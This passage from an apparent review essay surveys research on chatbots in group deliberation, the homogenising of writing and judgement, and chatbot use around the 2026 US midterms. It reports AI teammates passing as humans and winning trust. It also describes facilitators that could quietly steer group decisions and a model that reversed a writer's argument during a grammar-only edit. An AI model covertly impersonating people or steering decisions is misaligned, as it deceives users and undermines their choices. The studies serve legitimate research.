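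Message counts are also a crude measure of inclusion. If a quiet member speaks once and the facilitator repeats the suggestion to everyone, that member has more influence than the message count indicates. Repeating the suggestion can both include someone the group would have ignored and steer the group towards that person's numbers.

The study had no human facilitators, so it can't show whether a person would have caused similar shifts. The discussions were also short and friendly. A facilitator might do more to help a group with a real conflict, or have more opportunity to influence its decision.

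### Drafting the group's position

In 2024, Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, which writes a statement of a group's shared view. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who emphasised mutual understanding through discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the procedure. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements (for example, 32), and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions for them to rank again. The process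 takes about 15 minutes per question.

According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were less divided after the AI's mediation, but Tessler and colleagues found no such change in groups that only shared their opinions. The results were similar in a citizens' assembly chosen to match the country's demographics. This suggests that the system can work with people other than paid online volunteers, although its advantage over human mediators was modest.

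The AI may be only part of the reason people moved closer together. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports that opinions also moved towards the majority view in groups that preferred the human mediator's statement. Writing, criticising and ranking statements may therefore help bring people together no matter who drafts them. If so, the AI's main advantage would be that it can draft statements quickly for many groups.

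Later critics have questioned whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus, and Palomo Hernández, who argues that the designers' choices of training data, target and voting method reflect a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

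Judging a statement by endorsement also has a practical problem. People on both sides of an argument about police cameras could endorse a statement that society must balance safety and privacy while still disagreeing about whether to install the cameras.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, note that the system infers what members would prefer instead of asking them about every draft. This saves time, but it gives the system influence that members can't easily see. Members can criticise the statement they receive and vote against it, but if the system wrongly predicts that they will dislike a draft, it may discard that draft before they can read it or vote for it.

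### Chatbots used before people meet

A chatbot can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, a Google DeepMind and MIT study of 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The topics were work requirements for Medicaid (the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes), federal funding for public broadcasting, and live facial recognition by the police.

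Participants read a neutral introduction to one policy topic and then spent seven minutes on one of three tasks. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and help them examine their views. It asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three, without AI.

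The researchers scored the discussions with a version of the Discourse Quality Index, which rewards giving reasons, respecting other people's arguments and looking for common ground. Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected alone. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median control group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it was 0.38 standard deviations compared with the control groups.

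The chatbot seems to have affected when people reconsidered their opinions more than how much they changed them. Before the discussion, 30% of those who had talked to it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of the control group. By the end, the average change was almost the same size in all three conditions and went in the same direction, which suggests that the chatbot did not steer people towards one side. Group members' ratings also moved closer together during the discussion in every condition, and did so most among those who had talked to the chatbot.

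One weakness is that the same model, Gemma 4, both talked to participants and scored their discussions. It might have given higher scores to people who picked up some of its phrasing. Li and colleagues checked the scores against those of another Google model and had people check a sample of 108 messages, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The study also measured how people argued, not whether they reached better decisions. And everyone in a group prepared in the same way, whereas in a real meeting perhaps one member in five would prepare that way.

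Preparing with a chatbot can have a different effect if the chatbot takes a side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each person spent about five minutes with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed or gave both sides. They then discussed the question for about ten minutes with a research assistant, who followed a script and disagreed with them at first.

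After talking to the chatbot that disagreed with them, 59% of people changed their stated position, compared with 31% after the balanced chatbot and 33% after the one that agreed. The difference between the chatbots that disagreed and agreed was not statistically significant. A third of people changed their position even after hearing only support for it, which suggests that many had no firm opinion to begin with. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how many people would have changed their position anyway.

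The chatbot also seemed to affect how people talked to the assistant. People expressed agreement in 49% of their replies after using a chatbot that only agreed with them, 39% after a balanced one and 31% after one that disagreed. Members of a committee who had all prepared with flattering chatbots might therefore challenge one another too little. But each person contributed only about six of the replies that Song and colleagues analysed, so a few unusually agreeable people could account for much of the difference. The study also covered only one topic and used an old model, GPT-3.5.

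### Speaking for a member, or as one

Some people stay quiet in meetings because they fear the consequences of disagreeing. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways AI might help them. The 96 participants were in 24 groups of four, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" member who held a different view. In one version, the AI posted its own question or counterargument after every eight messages. In the other, the junior member could also send the AI an objection privately, and the AI would reword it and post it as its own. Because the AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, the seniors couldn't tell whether an objection came from the junior or the AI.

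The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and participants more satisfied. The private channel increased the junior members' participation but made them feel less safe and less satisfied, possibly because they got no credit for their objection and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was theirs. The seniors could also dismiss the objection more easily if they thought it came from a machine. These results depend on only 24 junior members, and the seniors had no power over them once the session ended. In a real workplace, junior members might value anonymity more and be harmed more by losing it.

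Lee and colleagues presented a person's view as the AI's, whereas *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presented AI systems as ordinary group members. Its 786 participants worked in groups of three on a survival problem, a piece of creative writing or an ethical dilemma. Each person had zero, one or two AI teammates, and participants were not told this beforehand.

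Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was a person. They identified AI teammates as AI 32% of the time, but mistook human teammates for AI 28% of the time. By the researchers' measure of sensitivity, this was no better than guessing. Participants who knew more about AI did no better. The messages did contain usable clues, since software could separate the AI messages from the human ones quite accurately. But participants relied on other clues, such as fast replies, that were poor guides to who was human.

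People responded strongly to how the AI behaved, even though they couldn't tell what it was. On average, they rated their trust in supportive AI teammates at 5.57 out of 7, in human teammates at 5.47, and in AI teammates that argued with them at 4.87. A hidden AI member could therefore earn about as much trust as a person just by being agreeable. Yan and colleagues studied recognition and trust, so their results don't show how much such a member would change a group's decision. They also studied strangers who communicated only by text, and a longtime colleague would be much harder to imitate.

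A group member that is secretly an AI can make an opinion look more popular than it is. In a group of one human and two AIs, the human might give in to an apparent majority, although both opposing opinions came from the same model.

### Several AI advisers that agree or disagree

People can find it hard to resist advice that several AI systems agree on, even when they know it comes from AI. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people in Japan make 50 predictions each, such as whether a person in a US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first on their own, then saw advice from one, three or five AI systems and answered again. Every adviser was right 70% of the time. The participants decided as individuals, but the experiment shows how a person reacts when several AI systems give an opinion.

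People did better with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. When predicting income, for example, they were right 73.7% of the time with three and 70.6% with one. Five advisers gave no clear improvement over one on any task. How the advisers voted mattered more than how many there were. The figures for people with three advisers show what happened when a participant's first answer differed from the advisers' majority.

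| Task | Switched when the majority was right: all three agreed | Switched when the majority was right: two against one | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: all three agreed | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Interest in a second date | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

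Unanimous advisers were more persuasive whether they were right or wrong. On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers opposed them and 60% of the time when one adviser agreed with them. A single dissenting adviser protected people from bad advice but also made them less willing to accept good advice.

The earlier calculations by Sasahara and colleagues raised the possibility that people would discard good advice because a panel was split. In this experiment, people still became more accurate after seeing a two-to-one split, but they did not clearly improve after a three-to-two split. Some participants said disagreement among the advisers confused them.

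The advisers were simpler than chatbots. They were small statistical models trained on the same data. GPT-4o wrote their explanations, and participants couldn't ask them questions. A person who can ask a dissenting chatbot why it disagrees might make better use of the dissent or be persuaded by whichever chatbot argues best.

### Telling help from steering

Researchers can judge whether a chatbot helped with a task by checking whether more groups found the correct answer, but a decision about how much to donate has no correct answer. Groups without a facilitator gave more money to Global Fund for Women, but that doesn't make their amount the right one, since the fastest typist may have set it.

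Researchers could instead test whether the outcome depends on the members or on the model. If similar groups gave their money to different charities depending on which model ran the discussion, the models would be adding biases of their own, even if they were instructed only to structure the discussion. The first experiment by Parisi and colleagues compared three models, but with only about 23 groups for each combination of model and charity, it was probably too small to detect a shift of a few percentage points.

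Timing probably matters as well. Group members have time to answer a weak argument that a chatbot raises before a meeting, but they may not notice if it leaves an objection out of a summary just before the vote. None of these experiments tested the same message at different times, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Members can also correct a chatbot more easily if they all see what it writes. When a summary gets someone's view wrong, that person can say so. If the chatbot writes to members privately, that person may not see the mistake, and two members may receive different accounts of the same discussion. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, private and shared facilitators led to correct decisions equally often, but participants rated the shared one higher on seven of eight questions. Some participants with private facilitators disliked that each member got different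 messages.

Even a shared chatbot facilitator could tend to emphasise one kind of proposal slightly without anyone in the room noticing. Each committee that used the model might see nothing unusual in its own decision, so only someone who compared the decisions of many committees would see the pattern.

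## Whether shared chatbots make people's words and judgements more alike

If a few similar chatbots suggest the same ideas to millions of people, those people may gradually become more alike, which is called homogenisation. Discussions of it often treat three separate claims as one: that chatbots' answers resemble one another, that people who use chatbots write more alike, and that people come to think or judge more alike.

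Suppose a town invites comments on a plan to close its main street to cars, and every chatbot suggests the same three arguments. The residents' letters could still vary, because one person asks about deliveries and another about noise, and some people rewrite what they get. Even if every letter repeats the same three arguments, the residents may keep their earlier opinions and vote accordingly. Researchers therefore need separate evidence on whether chatbots give similar suggestions, whether people's writing becomes more alike, and whether their opinions do.

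### How alike chatbots' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, such as requests for a slogan or a story. They asked more than 70 models 100 of these questions, 50 times each. To compare the answers, they converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The similarity score is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same content and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

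When a model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Jiang and colleagues argued that 0.8 is high because the similarity between answers to different questions was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because any two sensible answers to one question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. From the original answers, they picked out pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between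 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-question pairs in the original study, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models seem to repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

A larger gap is that Jiang and colleagues collected no answers from people. Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the answers of 43 of the original models and found that 90% compared time to a river. But people have used that comparison since ancient Greece, and might choose it almost as often. To find out, Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers to write metaphors, but suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

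*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using older human writing. The New York Times series Room for Debate, which ended in 2018, published essays by several invited writers on the same question. Kim and colleagues took 1,039 of these essays from 195 debates and had five models from different companies answer the same questions. Another model then identified each essay's main argument and judged which arguments overlapped. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models.

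One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious purification, cultural differences or the advertisers who profit from social anxiety.

The main weakness is that the human writers came from a debate series, whose editors have good reason to invite people who will disagree. Nine ordinary newspaper readers would probably have repeated one another more. But the gap is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

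### Variety that users have to ask for

A model may be able to produce many answers but usually give only one. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) therefore distinguish the variety users see by default from the variety they can get by asking for it, in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*. When they asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs. A student who has never heard of the others has little reason to ask for one, so the default variety probably matters more for what a population learns than the variety available on request.

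Models give more varied arguments when asked to. When Kim and colleagues told the models to vary their arguments as widely as possible, between 45% and 82% of each model's main arguments were unique. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made. The five models together produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that only one person had made.

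An operator could also ask on users' behalf in the system prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not clearly increase, so the instruction seems to have spread answers more evenly across ideas the models already used.

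The similarity seems to start when a model learns from raw text. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave a model a small set of training examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. Afterwards the model still called time a river in 48% of its metaphors and had not learned the sandwich comparison. It learned such an unlikely comparison only when they repeated the example five to seven times. Later training can strengthen a model's existing tendencies. Kim and colleagues tested two scoring models of the kind that developers use in post-training. In about 66% to 75% of the debates tested, these models gave higher scores to essays with common arguments than to essays with unique ones.

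### Chatbots compared with a web search

Even if chatbots' answers are narrow, they might be no narrower than the sources people would otherwise use. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 models with a Google search on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. The researchers gave each model 200 differently worded requests about each topic, split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

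They then calculated the effective number of distinct claims, which gives less weight to rare claims than a plain count does. If p is the share of all claims that falls in each group, the effective number is

exp(−Σ p ln p).

Four claims that appear equally often have an effective number of 4. If one of them makes up 97% of the total and the other three 1% each, the number falls to about 1.2.

The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621. Up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The press release, University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), says that GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but 2,621 is 15.7% less than 3,110. The press release opens with a warning of "knowledge collapse", the loss of rare ideas that Peterson modelled. The paper gives equal prominence to a more hopeful result, that answers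 have become more varied over three years in three of the four model families. Older results may therefore exaggerate how narrow current chatbots are.

Wright and colleagues also found more variety when models searched the web before answering, and less in large models than in small ones. Their method probably understates how much more varied web search results are than models' answers, because they could not sample the web's claims as completely. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways, so the comparison reflects the range of claims available to a population more than the range one person sees. Wright and colleagues also didn't check whether the claims were true, so some of the web's extra variety may be mistakes.

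### A shared preference for existing policies

Chatbots can also resemble one another in the advice they give. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots favour existing policies (published in Environmental Research Communications and described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo*, 2026). They wrote 24 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. In one version the pause is a new proposal, and in the other it is an existing policy that the staffer might repeal.

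Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers to these dilemmas, with trade-offs ranging from 1% to 100%. They supported a policy about 34% of the time when it was new and about 70% when it already existed. Only 6.2% of the variation in their answers depended on which chatbot was responding. People who consult different chatbots would therefore get advice that favours existing policies in much the same way, and this bias would not cancel out when a group combined their views.

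This comparison of two versions of the same dilemma shows that the wording matters, but not which answer is better. Some caution about repeal may be sensible, since undoing a policy has drawbacks that the dilemma does not list. Wynes and colleagues also found no strong sign of the preference in advice about recipes or home heating.

People also tend to favour the status quo, and the study did not test whether chatbots do so more. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes other research in which models showed a stronger bias towards inaction in moral dilemmas than people did. This is only indirect evidence about policy advice, because leaving someone in danger is a different choice from keeping a regulation.

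A shared preference among chatbots for existing policies would not necessarily make decisions more alike. Chatbots would tend to advise a county that already pauses its turbines to continue, and one that doesn't not to start. This would help to preserve the difference between the two counties.

### Whether people who use chatbots write more alike

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had it write little or none of their text.

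Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were much more alike, as measured by embeddings, than essays by a control group who wrote without it. The heavy users' essays were also neutral on the question 68.9% more often. Essays by people who used the model lightly looked much like the control group's.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money might both rely on the model and write a neutral essay, so the 68.9% figure may partly reflect who the heavy users were. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied as the control group. A neutral essay may therefore be weak evidence of what its writer thinks.

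Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They used embeddings to measure changes in content, and counted changes in vocabulary, parts of speech and emotional words.

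The models made larger changes than the students did, and their changes went in a common direction, whereas the students' varied. In a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students usually changed each part of speech by less than 5%. Even when asked for only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed one student's statement that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

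Every comparison starts from the same draft, so this is stronger evidence about the models' edits than about people's finished writing. The researchers accepted each revision whole, whereas the student might have noticed that Claude had reversed the argument. However, people left most of the AI versions unedited in the earlier experiment on political paragraphs, so writers would probably keep many such changes.

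That experiment also found that AI made writers seem more extreme, which appears to conflict with the neutral essays about money. The results may differ because a model strengthens an opinion it is given and hedges when it is given none. In the political experiment, the model always started from the writer's own opinion, whereas a heavy user can ask for an essay without stating one.

When people have a chatbot write an assessment, they may let it make the judgement as well as choose the words. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that detection software classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores about a point higher and focused less on a paper's clarity and importance. The software can make mistakes, and reviewers who break the conference's ban on generated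 reviews may also be more lenient or more hurried than others. If the difference comes from the models, widespread use could change which papers the conference accepts even if no reviewer's standards change.

### Whether people solve problems more alike

Similar wording is easier to separate from similar thinking in computer code than in ordinary prose, because two programs can use the same method with different variable names, or different methods with the same names. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026, so the contests from before ChatGPT serve as the comparison group.

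Many of these programs set a "random seed", a number that lets other people reproduce results that depend on chance. Programmers generally treat the choice of number as unimportant, but 42 has long been popular because of a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when OpenAI released ChatGPT to 91.9% by May 2026.

Burtch then compared whole programs, leaving out the seeds and comments. He measured their wording by counting the terms they used, and their approach by using embeddings designed to reflect what code does. For both wording and approach, he calculated the average distance between programs in the same contest and the number of independent ways in which they differed. The table shows how much the monthly trend changed after ChatGPT's release.

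| | Wording | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between programs | −0.0017 | −0.0007 (could be chance) |
| Number of independent ways in which programs differ | −0.160 | +0.044 (could be chance) |

The wording became more alike. The average distance was steady at about 0.78 before ChatGPT and had fallen by roughly 0.07 by mid-2026. Burtch found the same pattern among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it. The convergence was greatest in routine code, such as variable names and data-loading commands, and did not appear in the commands that run machine-learning algorithms.

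The evidence that approaches stayed varied is less conclusive. For average distance, the margin of error on the change in approach runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006, so approaches could have converged as fast as wording did. The count of independent differences is stronger evidence, because its margin of error excludes a fall nearly as large as the one in wording. But in contests where more programs had comments that looked AI-written, approaches were slightly closer together, by about half as much as wording was. The study therefore shows that approaches didn't narrow much, though they may have narrowed slightly.

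Burtch attributes the pattern to what people specify and what they delegate. A contestant tells the assistant which algorithm to use but doesn't mention the seed, so the algorithms stay varied while the seeds converge. Kaggle contestants also compete for rankings and prizes, which gives them a reason to look for an approach that others have missed. The result may not apply when someone asks a chatbot how to vote on an unfamiliar ballot measure, because that person delegates the choice itself.

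### Whether forecasters absorbed the models' errors

Forecasting allows a more direct test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of a yes on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Each model's error was its estimate minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of independent judgements, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

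Part of the 0.77 correlation between errors does not come from shared reasoning. If two strangers each give a fair coin roughly a 50% chance of landing heads, both forecasts will be too low if it lands heads and too high if it lands tails, so their errors will be correlated. The same is true of any two forecasters predicting any unpredictable event. Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research, but a fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same questions.

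To see whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He compared the combined human forecast from before November with the first one recorded after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but also towards the actual outcomes, as good forecasts do when news arrives. After adjusting for this, he estimated that people had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' answers, which could easily be due to chance.

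This result is weak evidence that forecasters were unaffected. If the true effect were 2.3%, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to a chatbot. In early 2023, ChatGPT was about two months old and none of the models Spiro tested had come out. The test therefore works only if the original ChatGPT leaned the same way as its successors and people had already begun to rely on it.

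Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models went wrong. Before ChatGPT's release, the human forecasts already had much the same pattern of bias as the models' forecasts. For example, both overestimated the chances of technological events by about 25 percentage points. The resemblance disappeared after the release, but that could be chance, since the comparison covered only five subject areas and 60 later questions. Spiro concludes that the models learned their biases from human writing. If so, chatbots may confirm people's existing errors more than they introduce new ones, whereas a second opinion from another person might have corrected those errors.

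### The case that thought is narrowing

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) combine the claims about answers, writing and thought into one argument in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review published in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in 2026. Language models learn to predict likely text, so they favour common phrases and ideas, especially those of English speakers in rich countries. People who write with the models pick up these habits, and their writing then influences others, including some who never use a chatbot. Sourati and colleagues also worry that the models' step-by-step reasoning will displace intuition and looser association. They argue that even a small, closed community develops some variety because its members live different lives, but that a system everyone uses may supply a standard answer before that variety can develop.

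Their evidence is strongest for language. Much of their evidence on reasoning concerns how models behave rather than how people do. For language, they cite research that found style becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. Such comparisons over time can't by themselves separate the effect of chatbots from other changes, but the essay revisions studied by Abdulhai and colleagues show directly how models could reduce variety.

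Sourati and colleagues draw conclusions about thought from language, relying on the idea that differences in expression reflect differences in thinking. That is often true, but people may still think differently after a machine has made their wording alike. The Kaggle contestants' code converged much more clearly than their methods did, and the heavy users in the essay experiment said the text did not sound like them.

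The evidence therefore indicates that chatbots give similar answers, at least when users don't ask for alternatives. It also indicates that people write more alike when they let a chatbot draft or revise their text, though not when they only consult it. The best evidence that people come to judge alike is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which a chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations closer together. Nobody has shown that such changes last or add up across a population. Studies of Kaggle contestants and Metaculus forecasters found no clear effect, but these people have unusually strong reasons to think for themselves, so that result is weak evidence about people who ask a chatbot about something they have never considered.

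Similar writing can deprive a group of information even if it changes no writer's mind. Suppose two hundred residents have twenty different reasons between them for opposing the closure of their main street. If their letters contain only the three reasons that chatbots suggest, the council will learn how many people object but miss most of their reasons.

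## What records of real use show

Whether a chatbot's slant matters to a whole population depends partly on how often people ask it about public issues. Company logs, surveys, tests of chatbots' answers and a few well-documented incidents give some idea of this.

### How often people ask about politics

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in mid-October, analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. Claude labelled the conversations by reading each one and answering a fixed set of questions about it. After the vote, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave figures for Election Day. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) uses other Anthropic data, from April and May, that group conversations by main topic.

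| What the figure counts | Period | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Politics as the main topic | April and May | about 0.5% |
| Any mention of politics, public policy or social issues | One week before mid-October | 5.75% |
| Any mention of politics, broadly defined | Election Day | about 10% |
| Elections or voting | One week before mid-October | 0.51% |
| Elections or voting | Election Day | over 5% |
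| Asking whom or what to vote for | One week before mid-October | 0.01% |

The figures of 0.5% and 5.75% differ mainly because they measure different things. If someone asks how new Medicaid rules will affect their mother's care, the conversation touches on public policy, but its main topic is probably health.

People talk to Claude about politics more around elections. In the eight states with enough data that held primaries in May, politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations in April to 0.5% in May. The share hardly changed in 22 states that voted later. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* estimates from this comparison that a primary raises the share by about 20%. The share of conversations about elections or voting rose roughly tenfold between the week that Anthropic sampled and Election Day, so use in an ordinary week is a poor guide to use when people are deciding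 how to vote.

Few people ask for a recommendation. In the October figures, people asked for one in about one election conversation in 50, and in the spring data 3% of political conversations ended in advice. In most of the others, people asked for information, such as where a candidate stands on an issue, and the answers can influence a vote even if they don't recommend anyone.

Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. The election experiments described earlier had their largest effect on a ballot measure, so people may be seeking advice in the contests where it is most likely to change their vote.

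The 0.01% figure is a rough estimate. In a sample of 250,000, it amounts to 25 conversations at most, so mislabelling one conversation in 10,000 could double or hide it. The figures also describe one company's users, who may differ from ChatGPT's, and that company has a commercial interest in showing that people don't let its product choose their candidates.

### Why few conversations can involve many people

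Surveys count people instead of conversations. Among American adults who use chatbots, 42% search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites surveys in which about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots and 60% read AI-generated summaries of search results. It also says that few voters knowingly ask chatbots about politics and elections. Someone who reads an AI summary of search results about an election may truthfully tell a pollster that they have never asked a chatbot about one.

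A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people, because most users talk to a chatbot about many things. The two shares are related as follows:

share of users who ask about elections = share of conversations about elections × average conversations per user ÷ average election conversations per person who has any.

If the average user has 20 conversations a week and everyone who asks about the election asks once, 0.51% of conversations would involve about 10% of users. If they each ask four times, the share of users would be about 2.6%. On the same assumption, at most 0.2% of users would request a voting recommendation in a week, but the total could grow over a campaign if different people asked each week.

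Counting conversations is also a poor way to measure influence. NPR reported that Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT. That could appear in a log as one conversation, the same as a question about when the polls close. Surveys have a similar problem, since a person who "gets news from chatbots" may do so every morning or may have tried it twice.

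### Tests of chatbots' answers

In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions for each state were ones a voter might ask, such as whether they can vote by mail. The other five contained misleading claims, for example about voting by non-citizens.

In English, 71% of answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Most of the rest left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in both languages, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete in English and 82% in Spanish. Muse Spark did worst, with 61% and 38%.

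Most of the models made some of the same errors. In Arizona, voters whose ballot signature officials can't verify had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Five of the six models gave the old deadline of five business days at least once. A voter who relied on it would have thought the deadline was Tuesday 10 November instead of Sunday 8 November, and might have got the same wrong answer from a second chatbot. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date information was hard for any model to find.

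The worse answers in Spanish could influence an election without anyone intending it. If Spanish-speaking voters favour one party and more of them miss a deadline because of these answers, that party loses votes. The study measured the answers but not how many people acted on them.

The models handled misleading claims better, refuting 91% of them in English and endorsing about 1%, though they did less well on subjects that fact-checkers had covered less. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a separate test in which chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots should be compared with search engines, which were never neutral either.

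Other tests had different results. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy had improved, but that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. These tests used different questions and standards, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

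Real voters may get better or worse answers than these tests suggest. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with changing or disputed rules, asked each question once, and reached five of the models through developers' tools that may lack the public apps' safeguards. But their questions were clearer than many voters' would be, which helped the models. For example, Utah asks for four identification digits on a mail ballot but can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the question was directly about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four mentioned the fallback.

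### Recommending candidates

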